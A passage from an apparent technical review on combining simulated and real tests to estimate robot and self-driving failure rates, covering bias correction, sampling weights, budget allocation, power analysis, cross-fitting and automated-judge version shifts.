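Suppose the simulated vehicle fails in 30% of wet scenarios and 10% of dry ones, and the real vehicle fails in 40% and 12%. The real failure rate is 17.6% over the target distribution but 28.8% in the paired drives. The corresponding simulated rates are 14% and 22%, so plain correction gives $28.8 - (22 - 14) = 20.8\%$. This is too high, but much closer than the estimate from the real tests alone, because the simulated vehicle also fails more often in rain. A smaller coefficient increases the error here, and with $\beta = 0.65$ the estimate is 23.6%. The evaluator could choose $\beta$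 for its low variance only because every value gave the same answer on average, which is no longer true.

The evaluator can detect this problem without extra tests. If both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution, their simulated averages should differ only by chance. In the table-clearing example with 40 shared failures, the averages were 25% and 22%, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 200 paired drives and 10,000 simulation-only ones, a gap of 22% against 14% is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a hundred programmes. Passing the check proves little, though, because if the simulator does not model something that differs between the two sets, such as worn tyres, the simulated averages will agree and the estimate can still be biased.

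It is best to prevent the problem by drawing one list of scenarios from the target distribution and choosing the real tests from it at random. Badithela and colleagues define their method this way, and so does *Beyond Binary Success*. This was hard for Badithela and colleagues to do in practice because they had only about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed. They therefore took more than 2,100 simulation-only objects from a separate repository, removed those with no real counterpart in category or shape, and treated the 120 as representative of the objects they cared about. The bias correction then depends on how similar the two collections are, which no formula can guarantee.

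A driving team can't assign the weather at random, but it can use *stratification*, which means computing a separate corrected estimate for each kind of weather and weighting each estimate by how common that weather is in deployment. In the example this gives $0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 12 = 17.6\%$, which is correct.

*Weighting* achieves the same thing by counting each paired drive according to how over- or under-represented it is. A wet drive gets a weight of $0.2/0.6$, or one third, and a dry drive gets $0.8/0.4$, or 2. Weighting reduces precision, however. A common measure of the remaining precision is the *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 120 wet and 80 dry drives it is 120, so the unbalanced 200 pairs are worth about 120 pairs in the right proportions. Luo and colleagues suggest using this kind of weighting, as a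 form of importance sampling, to correct for their field's habit of collecting "interesting" scenarios, although they assume in their analysis that no such selection occurs.

Weighting can't make up for missing scenarios. If no paired drive took place on snow, no weighting of the pairs can estimate the simulator's error on snow. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, had a similar problem when they evaluated new language models by reweighting answers logged from an old one. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was above 80% of the actual one, but the weighted estimates put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, because the log contained too few answers like those the new models would write. A high effective sample size is therefore no substitute for checking which scenarios the pairs cover.

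The evaluator also has to decide which average to estimate. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that there are several reasonable targets when labelled and unlabelled cases come from different distributions. For example, if moderators label only some of the comments on a website, the evaluator could estimate the share of problematic comments among all comments or only among the unlabelled ones. For a vehicle or a robot, the target is usually the average over the deployment mix. If neither the paired tests nor the simulation-only runs match that mix, both sets need weights.

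Sampling with known but unequal probabilities can reduce the variance. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 0.6 in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. The variance is lowest when the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to its share times its standard deviation, which gives a ratio of $0.2 \times 0.6$ to $0.8 \times 0.3$. One third of the real tests should then be wet, although rain makes up only a fifth of the target distribution. Once the deployment weights are applied to the results, the variance is 10% lower than if the tests were split in proportion to the weather. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives similar rules for deciding whether to pay for the expensive rater on each input, and finds that the benefit depends partly on how much the variance of the cheap rater's errors differs between inputs. Oversampling likely failures is similar, but its purpose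 is to find events that a random sample would miss.

### Pairing a real test with a simulated one

In driving, pairs usually come from *log replay*, in which a vehicle records a real drive and engineers then run the driving software in a simulation of the recorded scene. Luo and colleagues describe a range of versions. In simple ones, the software responds to the recorded scene but can't change it. In complex ones, other road users react to the simulated vehicle, and the simulator regenerates what the cameras would have seen. Their real-world driving experiment used a simulator that reconstructs the scene and can render new camera views when the simulated vehicle leaves the real vehicle's path.

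A pair requires that the software under test drove the real vehicle. Logs of human drivers or other systems contain no real outcome for that software, but they can supply scenarios for simulation-only runs. Luo and colleagues also allow looser pairs, in which an evaluator matches a real drive with a similar scenario from a database, or with the average simulated result for a category such as urban driving at night. Looser matching usually lowers the correlation, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as the evaluator applies the same matching rule to the simulation-only scenarios.

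Robot arms have no traffic logs to replay, so researchers rebuild the real scene in simulation. Badithela and colleagues made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and matched its size and position to the real object's. They copied the camera calibration and control frequency from the real robot, covered the simulated table with the real table's texture and imported a 3D scan of the background. *Beyond Binary Success* rebuilds its scenes with *3D Gaussian Splatting*, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs.

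Even a perfect reconstruction may disagree with the real test, because both robots are partly random. Some policies start each movement from random numbers, and a cup that stands a few millimetres to the left may slip instead of being lifted. Badithela and colleagues reduced this disagreement by giving the real and simulated policies the same *random seed*, the number that determines all the random choices. They also ran the simulation from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one and averaged the results.

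The value of averaging is easy to calculate. Let $V_s$ be the part of the proxy's variance that comes from differences between scenarios and $V_r$ the part that comes from run-to-run noise unrelated to the real outcome. Averaging $K$ runs divides only the noise by $K$, so

$$\rho_K^2 = \rho_\infty^2 \cdot \frac{V_s}{V_s + V_r/K}$$

where $\rho_\infty^2$ is the squared correlation with unlimited repeats. If the two parts are equal, a single run gives half of the attainable $\rho^2$, five runs give 83% and twenty give 95%. Suppose the attainable value is 0.4. With 200 paired tests and unlimited simulation-only runs, one run per paired scene makes the estimate as precise as 250 real tests would, five runs make it 300, and twenty make it 323. Most of the gain comes from the first few repeats.

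The simulation-only scenarios don't need repeats. For a fixed number of runs, 10,000 scenarios simulated once give a more precise average than 500 scenarios simulated 20 times, because the larger set also averages out the differences between scenarios. The evaluator can repeat runs on the pairs only without biasing the linear correction, because the average of 20 runs has the same expected value as a single run. The correction could be biased if a curved prediction model processed the proxy first. Luo and colleagues assume one run per scenario and leave the best division of repeats to future work.

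Repeats in the simulator can't remove randomness in the real outcome. Badithela and colleagues note that real trials from the same starting position can end differently, and a single real trial contains all of that noise. Repeats also won't help much if the scenarios hardly differ in difficulty. In one experiment, the correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05 when they left out the hardest of four starting positions. An evaluator shouldn't add hard scenarios just to raise the correlation, since the target distribution determines which scenarios belong. But a correlation measured on a varied set of tables may not carry over to a narrower one.

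### Dividing a budget between real and simulated tests

Once 200 real tests are paid for, running more simulations always reduces the variance a little. But if simulated and real tests share one budget, each simulated run uses money that could have gone toward a real test.

Let $C$ be the cost of a real test divided by the cost of a simulated run, and let $r$ be the total number of simulated runs per real test, including the run that completes the pair. One real test together with its simulated runs then costs $C + r$. Since $N/(n+N)$ equals $1 - 1/r$, the variance of the tuned estimate for a fixed budget is proportional to

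$$(C + r)\left(1 - \rho^2 + \frac{\rho^2}{r}\right)$$

A larger $r$ raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is smallest at

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{C\,\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Iyanda and Arief give this rule for a learned predictor and a grid simulator, and Peherstorfer and colleagues give a version for any number of proxies. If the result is below 1, the proxy isn't worth using.

If a real test costs as much as 100 simulated runs and $\rho^2$ is 0.4, the rule gives $\sqrt{100 \times 0.4/0.6}$, or about 8 simulated runs per real test. The budget for 200 real tests would then cover about 185 paired tests and 1,320 simulation-only runs. The resulting estimate would have 30% less variance than one from 200 real tests, making it as precise as one from 285. With 50 simulated runs per real test, the same budget would cover only 133 pairs, and the estimate would be as precise as one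 from 219 real tests.

| Cost ratio $C$ | $\rho^2 = 0.2$ | $\rho^2 = 0.4$ | $\rho^2 = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 runs, 7% more variance | 2.6 runs, 5% less | 6.3 runs, 47% less |
| 100 | 5 runs, 12% less | 8.2 runs, 30% less | 20 runs, 71% less |
| 1,000 | 16 runs, 17% less | 26 runs, 37% less | 63 runs, 77% less |

Each cell gives the best number of simulated runs per real test and the change in variance compared with spending everything on real tests. In the top left cell, even the best division is worse than buying no simulation at all. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the general condition, which for one proxy is

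$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \sqrt{\rho^2/C} < 1$$

At a correlation of 0.5, a real test has to cost at least 14 times as much as a simulated run, and at 0.3, at least 42 times as much. Most simulators of physical robots probably meet this condition easily. A large language model acting as judge may not, particularly if the alternative is a quick human check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for automated judges, and notes that its version leaves out the cost of judging the human-labelled cases.

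The same cost calculation applies to repeated simulator runs on the paired scenes. At a cost ratio of 100, simulating each scene five times instead of once adds about 4% to the cost of a pair. In the earlier example, this raises $\rho^2$ from 0.2 to 0.33, so the extra runs are well worth including.

The rule leaves out the cost of building the simulator, which for a single evaluation may exceed all the other costs combined. It also requires a value of $\rho^2$ before the evaluator has run the tests needed to estimate it. A moderate error in that value does little harm, because the variance is fairly flat around the best division. If the evaluator in the example used 16 simulated runs per real test instead of 8, the variance would be only about 3% higher.

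### How many real tests to plan for

Often the number of simulated cases is already fixed, and the evaluator only has to decide how many real tests to run. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) addresses this case. It starts from the *power* of a statistical test, the probability that the test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists.

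To detect a difference $\Delta$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the standard error must be at most $\Delta/2.8$. Using real tests alone therefore requires $n_r = \mathrm{Var}(Y)/(\Delta/2.8)^2$. Chen and colleagues then solve for the number of paired tests that gives the same standard error, and get the quadratic formula that Luo and colleagues use to compare paired and unpaired tests.

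Detecting a failure rate that differs from 30% by 10 points takes 165 real tests without simulation, or 100 paired tests with $\rho^2 = 0.4$ and 10,000 simulation-only runs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 660 real tests without simulation, or 406 paired tests. The fraction of real tests saved is close to $\rho^2$, here 40%, which Chen and colleagues recommend as a rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb assumes unlimited simulation, so it can be far too optimistic in practice. The researchers planned one study of two types of pancreas cell, with predictions for 500 unlabelled cells. A conventional design needed 785 expert labels. One predictor had a $\rho^2$ of 0.97, so by the rule of thumb about 24 labels should have been enough. The full formula gave 325, because the average prediction over only 500 cells was uncertain. In a simulation with 50 labelled cases, the benefit of adding unlabelled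 ones levelled off at about 10 to 20 per labelled case.

Chen and colleagues warn that their formulas become noticeably unreliable with fewer than 20 labelled cases. In their simulations with 20 labels and a very accurate classifier, the formula overstated the power by about 10%. Strongly skewed outcomes caused larger errors in small samples. This matters for robotics, where 20 to 40 trials are normal. With 20 pass-or-fail trials and a failure rate of 30%, the coefficient, the correlation and the standard error all depend on an expected six failures.

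A small pilot also estimates the correlation poorly. If 20 pilot pairs give a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, the usual approximate 95% interval for the correlation corresponds to a $\rho^2$ between 0.07 and 0.7, so the actual saving could be negligible or large. With 100 pilot pairs, the range is about 0.25 to 0.54. It seems prudent to plan with a value near the lower end.

Two policies being compared should run on the same scenarios. The outcome is then the difference between their real results on each table, and the proxy is the difference between their simulated results. Chen and colleagues show that the saving depends on the correlation between these two differences, which can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either policy alone. A simulator may predict very well which tables are hard but give no indication of which of two good policies will handle a hard table better.

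### Reusing pairs after a version change

Paired tests are expensive, so evaluators want to keep using them when the software changes. Whether they can depends on what changed.

If only the simulator changed, the real outcomes are still valid. The evaluator can run the new simulator on the recorded scenes to get new pairs without repeating the real tests, as long as nobody used those outcomes to improve the simulator. This is a good reason to record every real test in enough detail to reconstruct it.

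The same applies to an automated judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open-weight language models scored the same proposals for machine-learning papers. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still distinguished between them, and 59% of the top 30% of proposals changed. Zhang and Yang separate such changes into shifts of the whole scale, reorderings of the cases, and losses of resolution.

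A shift in the judge's scale does no harm if one version of the judge scores every answer. But if the old judge scored the human-labelled answers and the new judge scored the rest, the estimate will be wrong by $\beta$ times the shift. If the new judge ranks the answers differently, the correlation changes and the evaluator must recompute the coefficient. If it gives nearly every answer the same score, almost no correlation remains and the evaluator is effectively left with the human labels alone. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of cases to identify the kind of change before anyone relies on the new judge. They settled their thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the rule then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of commercial models. Rescoring the labelled answers with the new judge costs little, and the human labels remain valid as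 long as the answers don't change.

If the system under test has changed, the old real outcomes apply to the previous version. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that task definitions, scoring procedures and reference standards can often be kept after such an update, but that claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. Simulating the new version and applying the correction measured on the old one works only if the simulator's average error is the same for both.

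Landesberg and Narayan test that assumption. They use answers from one language model to learn a conversion from a judge's scores to expert ratings. For each new model or time period, they collect a small new sample of expert ratings and check whether the average residual is zero. If it is, they reuse the conversion; otherwise, they recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score. On 4,961 prompts, with a stronger language model standing in for the experts, the conversion passed this check for three other systems. It failed for a fourth, deliberately made unhelpful, whose ratings it overstated by 0.31.

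That was a very large shift, and small samples are much worse at finding modest ones. With the residual variance of 0.1475 from the earlier worked example and a fresh batch of 50 pairs, the standard error of the average residual is 5.4 points, so the test would miss a true shift of 6 points about 80% of the time. Detecting that shift with 80% power would take about 320 pairs, more than the original evaluation used. Passing the test therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how large a shift the batch could have missed.

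*HERO* (2026) uses expert labels from earlier evaluation rounds, collected with known selection probabilities, to learn which cheap raters are reliable, then applies this to a new task with no expert labels. The known probabilities protect against a skewed selection of old cases. But a rater who was reliable in earlier rounds may not be reliable on the new task, and the evaluator can't check this without new expert labels.

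For these reasons, the evaluator should use a fresh batch of randomly chosen pairs to check the residuals under each important condition as well as their overall average. A simulator that has started to overestimate risk in rain and underestimate it in dry weather can still have the same average residual. The evaluator should also re-estimate the correlation from this batch, since an update that leaves the bias unchanged may still remove most of the gain in precision. It is often safest to compute the correction from the fresh pairs alone and use the old ones to train a predictor of the real outcome, because the predictor's errors reduce precision but do not bias the estimate.

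## Training a model to predict the real outcome

A tuned coefficient can only rescale the simulator's output, so it gains almost nothing when the correlation is low. But the correlation can be low because the simulator is right about some kinds of scenario and wrong about others, and the paired tests can show which kinds it gets right.

Suppose that three tables in ten hold glassware. The simulated camera sees glass perfectly, so the simulated robot never fails on those tables, whereas the real robot fails on most of them. The 200 paired tests come out as follows:

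| Kind of table | Paired tests | Simulated failures | Real failures | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glassware | 60 | 0 | 36 | 60% |
| No glassware, simulated robot fails | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| No glassware, simulated robot succeeds | 100 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

The correlation between simulated and real failures is only 0.22, so $\rho^2$ is 0.05. With 10,000 simulation-only runs, the tuned estimate is as precise as one from 210 real tests. The evaluator can make it more precise by replacing each simulated result with the real failure rate for that kind of table: 0.60, 0.50 or 0.04. The correlation then rises to 0.57 and $\rho^2$ to 0.33, and the estimate is as precise as one from 295 real tests.

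With dozens of features instead of one, a trained model has to do this sorting. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues call such a model a *metric correlator function*. For one set of driving experiments, they used a neural network with three hidden layers, which took four simulated metrics and a description of the traffic scene as inputs. For the four-legged robot, they used a network with two layers of four units each, which took the simulated result and the commanded velocity. A few dozen pairs probably can't support a larger network.

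Let $x$ be everything the evaluator knows about a scenario before the real test, including the simulated result, and let $f(x)$ be the model's prediction of $Y$. This prediction replaces $G$ in the earlier formulas. Every input must also be available for the simulation-only scenarios, because the method averages the predictions over them. For example, the model can use whether a table holds glass, but not whether the real gripper slipped, since that is known only after a real test.

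### Trusting the model or correcting it

An evaluator who has a model of the simulator's error can either trust its predictions or use real tests to correct them. Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced the best-known model for the first purpose in 2001. In simplified notation, they wrote the real measurement as

$$Y(x) = c\,S(x,t) + \delta(x) + e$$

Here $S(x,t)$ is the simulator's output when physical settings such as friction have the values $t$, $c$ is a scaling coefficient and $e$ is random noise. The function $\delta(x)$ is the *discrepancy*, the error that remains even with the right settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan insisted on including it because every simulator uses simplifications that don't match reality exactly, as *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) explains.

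Nobody knows the shape of $\delta$ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a *Gaussian process* prior, a probability distribution over functions that usually gives similar scenarios similar errors. The model then predicts the error in an untested scenario from the errors in similar tested ones. Far from any test, the predicted error approaches the mean of the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) describes a version in which that mean is an adjustable constant. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes the version in which it is zero, so the predicted error far from any test is close to zero and the estimate there relies on the simulator alone.

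A well-known weakness of this model is that the data can't separate a wrong setting from wrong physics. If a simulated cup slides too far, the friction setting may be too low or the contact physics may be wrong. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that separating the two requires assumptions about the form of the error, and that the prior can continue to influence the estimated settings no matter how much data is collected. But an evaluator who wants a failure rate needs good predictions more than the true friction. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, point out that the method predicts the physical response more robustly than it estimates the settings. According to the 2026 review, many still consider the method a gold standard for prediction between tested conditions.

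Using a model's predictions in place of real outcomes gives an unbiased failure rate only if the prediction errors average zero over the target distribution. Mozer shows that when an analyst keeps the real outcomes where they exist and fills in predictions everywhere else, the bias equals the average prediction error times the share of cases without a real outcome. With 200 real tests and 10,000 other tables, that share is 98%, so a model that understates failures by 5 percentage points makes the estimate 4.9 points too low. Adding simulated runs increases the bias slightly because it raises that share.

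Even a sensible prior can produce such an error. In the original table-clearing example, the simulator understated failures by 8 points, which the evaluator could measure with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the error is the same on every table and gives it a prior with mean zero and standard deviation 5 points. The usual Bayesian formula multiplies the measured error by $25/(25 + 2.4^2) = 0.81$. The average correction is therefore 6.5 points instead of 8, and the estimate is 1.5 points too low on average. The correction also varies less from one set of tests to the next, which almost offsets the effect of this bias on the mean squared error. The bias shrinks as real tests accumulate. The danger is greater in conditions with no real tests, because the evaluator has no data there that could show the prior is wrong.

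Correcting the model with held-out real tests requires no assumption about the shape of the error, but the tests must be a random sample from the target distribution and must not have been used in training. The correction applies only to the average, so it can't be used to predict how the robot will do on a particular table or in untested weather. For those questions a discrepancy model may be the only option, and the answer depends on the model's assumptions. An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by using a discrepancy model's prediction as $f(x)$ and then correcting it with held-out tests.

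### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

A flexible model can memorise its training cases. If it reproduces all 200 real outcomes exactly, every residual is zero, so the residuals can't correct the model's errors on other tables. A simulator tuned on the pairs has the same problem. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the problem to the average residual, which is biased when the same cases both train and score the model. The risk is smaller for less flexible models. A model that consists of three failure rates computed from 200 pairs can memorise little, and using it on those same pairs amounts to post-stratification.

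*Sample splitting* avoids the problem by setting some pairs aside for training. Luo and colleagues do this in *Sim2Val*. They train the model on one part of the pairs, then apply it to the remaining pairs and to all the simulation-only runs, and compute the tuned estimate without the training pairs. The estimate is then protected from memorising, but fewer pairs remain for the average. When $N$ is large, training improves on the raw simulator only if

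$$\frac{n_{\text{est}}}{n} > \frac{1-\rho_f^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $n_{\text{est}}$ is the number of pairs left for the estimate and $\rho_f$ is the correlation of the model's predictions with the real outcome. In the glassware example the right-hand side is 0.71, so the evaluator can spend at most about 58 of the 200 pairs on training.

Luo and colleagues give a more lenient condition, which compares how much of the variance each proxy removes but ignores that pairs used for training can't be used in the average. By that condition, training on half of the pairs would be worthwhile here, although it would give a less precise estimate than 200 real tests with no simulator. The loss of pairs also matters in their own results, where training on 50 of the 200 pairs for the four-legged robot raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only about 6%.

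*Cross-fitting* lets every pair contribute to both training and estimation. With 200 pairs and five folds, it works as follows:

1. Divide the pairs at random into five folds of 40.
2. Train five models, each on the 160 pairs outside one fold.
3. Predict each pair's outcome with the model whose training left that pair out, and compute the 200 residuals.
4. Predict the outcome of every simulation-only run with all five models and average the five predictions.
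5. Add the average residual to the average of these predictions.

If $\bar f$ is the average of the five models and $f^{(-i)}$ is the model trained without pair $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bar f(x'_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - f^{(-i)}(x_i)\right]$$

Each model is trained without the simulation-only runs or its held-out fold, so its average prediction has the same expected value over both. These expected values cancel, leaving $\theta$. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Zrnic and Candès, proves this and finds that the results are more stable than those from a single split, because they average over several trained models. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) traces the idea to work on missing data and related problems in the 1990s.

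For the glassware example, the options compare like this:

| Use of the 200 pairs | Pairs left for the average | Equivalent real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw simulated result, no training | 200 | 210 |
| Train on 100 | 100 | 148 |
| Train on 40 | 160 | 236 |
| Cross-fitting | 200 | 295 |

These figures assume that the model learns the three failure rates exactly. Rates estimated from only 40 pairs would be noisy, which would lower the 236 to about 216, hardly better than the raw simulator. Cross-fitting trains each model on 160 pairs, so this noise would lower the 295 only to about 288.

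Linked tests must go into the same fold. If the robot made five trials on each table, for example, all five must stay together, or the model could learn the result for that table from the other four. The evaluator can also multiply all the predictions by a tuned coefficient. Chen and colleagues show that the usual variance formula then still applies in large samples, if the separately trained models become nearly identical as the data grow. With 20 or 40 pairs, the models may differ a lot.

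### What the training should minimise

Most prediction software minimises the *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. This has two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \mathrm{Var}(Y - f) + (\text{average of } Y - f)^2$$

The correction removes the average residual, so only the variance of the residual affects the precision of the estimate. Suppose one model overstates every failure probability by 15 points and has a residual variance of 0.120, while another is right on average and has a residual variance of 0.135. The second has the lower mean squared error (0.135 versus 0.1425), so the usual criterion selects it, but the first gives an estimate with 11% less variance.

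Minimising mean squared error and minimising residual variance often lead to the same model. If training can add any constant to the predictions, a model with the smallest possible mean squared error also has the smallest residual variance. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) notes that the two objectives coincide for a simple mean under some conditions, but can diverge for other quantities, where some cases affect the answer more than others. Even for a mean, they can lead to different models when the training data come from a region or simulator with a different average, or when the evaluator is choosing among finished models.

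A small number of simulation-only runs also changes the objective. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, a method for learning from unpaired data, propose minimising

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y - f) + \frac{n}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The second term penalises predictions that vary a lot, because this makes their average over $N$ scenarios uncertain. The best model therefore shrinks its predictions towards their mean by the factor $N/(n+N)$, which the tuned coefficient already includes. Evaluators can get the same result with ordinary software by training the model and then multiplying its predictions by that coefficient.

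### Learning from unpaired data

A team often has far more test results than pairs. The extra results may come from earlier versions of the software, vehicles in another country, or simulated scenes that nobody has set up in a laboratory. The team can't safely use these results to correct the estimate, but they can help train a predictor without biasing the estimate, as can old pairs after a software update.

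X4Val does this in three steps. First, an existing image model converts each scenario, from any source, into a list of numbers that describes it (an *embedding*). A second model then learns to predict the outcome, training mostly on the plentiful data and finishing on the real tests from the target setting. Finally, the cross-fitted estimate averages the second model's predictions over untested target scenarios and corrects them with the held-out real tests. The method needs a random set of untested scenarios from the target distribution, with the same descriptive inputs as the tested ones, but it doesn't need pairs.

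Luo and colleagues trained a small driving policy on recordings from the United States and estimated its performance in Germany. The inputs were an embedding of the front-camera image and the vehicle's velocity and acceleration. They had American results for training, varying numbers of German results, and 86,848 further German scenes without results. X4Val cut the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20% compared with using the German results alone, equivalent to having 18 to 25% more of them. It also did better than cross-fitting on German data alone, and better than a model trained on American data and then adjusted with 5% of the German results.

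The outcome in this study was the distance between the position the policy planned for three seconds ahead and the position the recorded vehicle reached. This is an *open-loop* metric, because the policy never drove a vehicle and its plans had no effect on what happened next. The experiment therefore shows that prediction errors on American roads help to predict those on German roads, but it does not show whether the same is true of collisions or other events in real driving.

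**A new software version.** The second study used six versions of a driving policy, each trained on more data than the one before. Each of the five older versions had 1,000 scenarios with both an open-loop and a *closed-loop* result, in which the policy controls a simulated vehicle and its errors affect what happens next. The newest version had 200 such pairs and 257 further scenarios without closed-loop results. The model learned a numerical summary of each policy from a set of its scenarios and results, so that it could adapt its predictions to the newest version. X4Val reduced the variance by 38.4%. The "real" outcome in this study was also simulated. It was the simulated vehicle's distance from the recorded path three seconds after the policy took over.

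With 200 pairs and only 257 untested scenarios, even a perfect predictor could have removed only 56% of the variance. The researchers report a correlation of about 0.83 between their proxy signals and the closed-loop metric, for which the standard formula gives a reduction of about 39%, almost exactly what they obtained. The older versions may have contributed little to this reduction. A simpler method that trained only on a small share of the newest version's pairs achieved about 34% once the researchers tuned its coefficient, so the older data and cross-fitting together added only about 4 percentage points.

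Without tuning, the simpler method's variance was 2.8 times that of the plain average. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the small set of 257 scenarios. The small set can't be the whole explanation, because a correctly scaled predictor with a correlation of 0.83 would still have done slightly better than the plain average. The proxies probably also varied too much. In the German study, which had 86,848 scenarios, tuning improved the variance reduction by only about 3 percentage points.

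Only the third study used real executions of the policy under test. A robot arm had to stack a red cube on a green one. The team ran 100 real trials and 5,000 simulated ones, with a separate policy trained for each setting. They could not pair real trials with simulated ones because they had no equipment to measure the exact positions of the real cubes. Instead, they photographed 200 further arrangements of the real cubes without running the robot, which is much quicker than a full trial. They trained the model to predict success from a trial's first image, using the 5,000 simulated trials and then the real trials, which they split into 2, 4, 5 or 10 folds.

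The variance was lower than with the real trials alone for every number of folds, and tended to fall further with more folds, since each model was then trained on more real trials. Luo and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a chart, but with 100 trials and 200 photographs it could not have exceeded two thirds. They repeated the analysis 20 times with different random seeds for each number of folds, but always with the same 100 trials, so the repetitions show how much the result depends on the split, not how close the estimates were to the true success rate. Encouragingly, even a different policy in a simulator could help, probably because cubes that lie far apart and near the edge of the image are hard to stack in both settings, as the researchers also suggest.

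### The ceiling set by the inputs

No model can predict the part of the real outcome that its inputs don't determine. Iyanda and Arief make this exact for outcomes that are 0 or 1. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of failure given the inputs $x$. Any prediction $f(x)$ then satisfies

$$\rho^2(Y,f) = \rho^2(\eta,f)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The first factor measures how well the model has learned the failure probabilities and can't exceed 1. The second is the share of the outcome's variance that the inputs determine and is the same for every model. The formula holds because, once the inputs are fixed, the remaining variation in $Y$ is unrelated to anything a model could compute from them.

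In the glassware example, the failure probabilities are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.04, and their variance is 0.069. Dividing by 0.21 gives a ceiling of 0.33. Predicting with the three failure rates already reaches this ceiling, so a larger network with the same inputs would add nothing. Suppose, however, that the robot fails on 90% of the tables where the glass is wet and 30% of those where it is dry, and that half of the glassware tables have wet glass. Recording whether the glass is wet raises the ceiling to 0.46, and the 200 pairs can then be worth 362 real tests instead of 295.

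Iyanda and Arief compared models of different strength on a synthetic simulator of grid outages, for which they could calculate the ceiling. A rule based on temperature alone reached a $\rho^2$ of about 0.25, a linear model about 0.40, and an ensemble of decision trees 0.60 to 0.64. The ceiling was 0.63 to 0.65. A better model therefore helped a lot until it neared the ceiling, after which only better inputs could help. Halving the noise that the inputs didn't capture raised the ceiling from 0.64 to 0.79, and doubling it lowered the ceiling to 0.38. They conclude that utilities should invest in better inputs before better models. That seems right for a team that already has a competent model, but in their own experiment, replacing the linear model would have helped more than halving the noise.

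An evaluator can estimate the highest achievable $\rho^2$ by running each scenario twice in real tests. The correlation between the repeated outcomes equals the share of variance that comes from differences between scenarios. If it is 0.5, no description of the scenario can give a $\rho^2$ above 0.5, because the rest of the variance is chance within the trial. If it is 0.9 and the best model reaches only 0.3, the evaluator should look for missing inputs or a better model.

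### Using predictions only where they help

When there are too few real tests to train a good predictor, the evaluator may still be able to learn in which scenarios the existing proxy is misleading. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes *filtered prediction-powered inference*, which uses the proxy only in the other scenarios.

In one example, the outcome is $Y = X + \varepsilon$, where $X$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The prediction is $(X-1)^2 - 1$, which is high when $X$ is far from its mean in either direction. Its correlation with the outcome is zero, so the tuned coefficient is zero and the predictions don't reduce the variance. But above $X = 1$ the predictions rise with the outcome. If the analyst keeps those predictions and replaces the others with zero, the correction removes up to 16% of the variance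 when there is little noise. The estimate stays unbiased because the analyst applies the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled cases.

The general rule first subtracts the proxy's mean, so that a positive value predicts an above-average outcome. The filter then keeps a scenario if its true expected outcome is on the side of the average that the proxy predicts. Xu and Sun prove that a correct filter that excludes some but not all scenarios gives strictly lower variance than a tuned coefficient alone. Learning the filter requires only the direction of each difference from the average, which takes less data than learning its size.

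On the glassware tables, the simulated robot never fails, so the proxy predicts fewer failures than average, but the real robot fails more often than average. The filter therefore sets the centred proxy to zero on those tables and keeps it on the others. This raises $\rho^2$ from 0.05 to 0.11 and makes the estimate as precise as one from 224 real tests, compared with 210 for the raw simulator and 295 for predicting the failure rates. Filtering removes the misleading results without replacing them with better predictions, so it makes most sense when the evaluator can't reliably estimate the failure rates.

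Xu and Sun tested a version of the method on human comparisons of language models' answers. They wanted to estimate how often people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview to its rivals, using GPT-5.2 as an automated judge. People preferred GPT-4 in 76% of the 5,360 comparisons. The judge agreed with the human choice in 72% of cases, less often than if it had picked GPT-4 every time. Its correlation with the human choices was 0.18, and tuning the coefficient gave only a marginal improvement. Xu and Sun then trained a simple classifier to predict from the text whether the judge and the human would agree, and used it as the filter. The filtered estimate had the lowest average squared error of the four methods they compared, at every sample size from 100 to 500 human labels.

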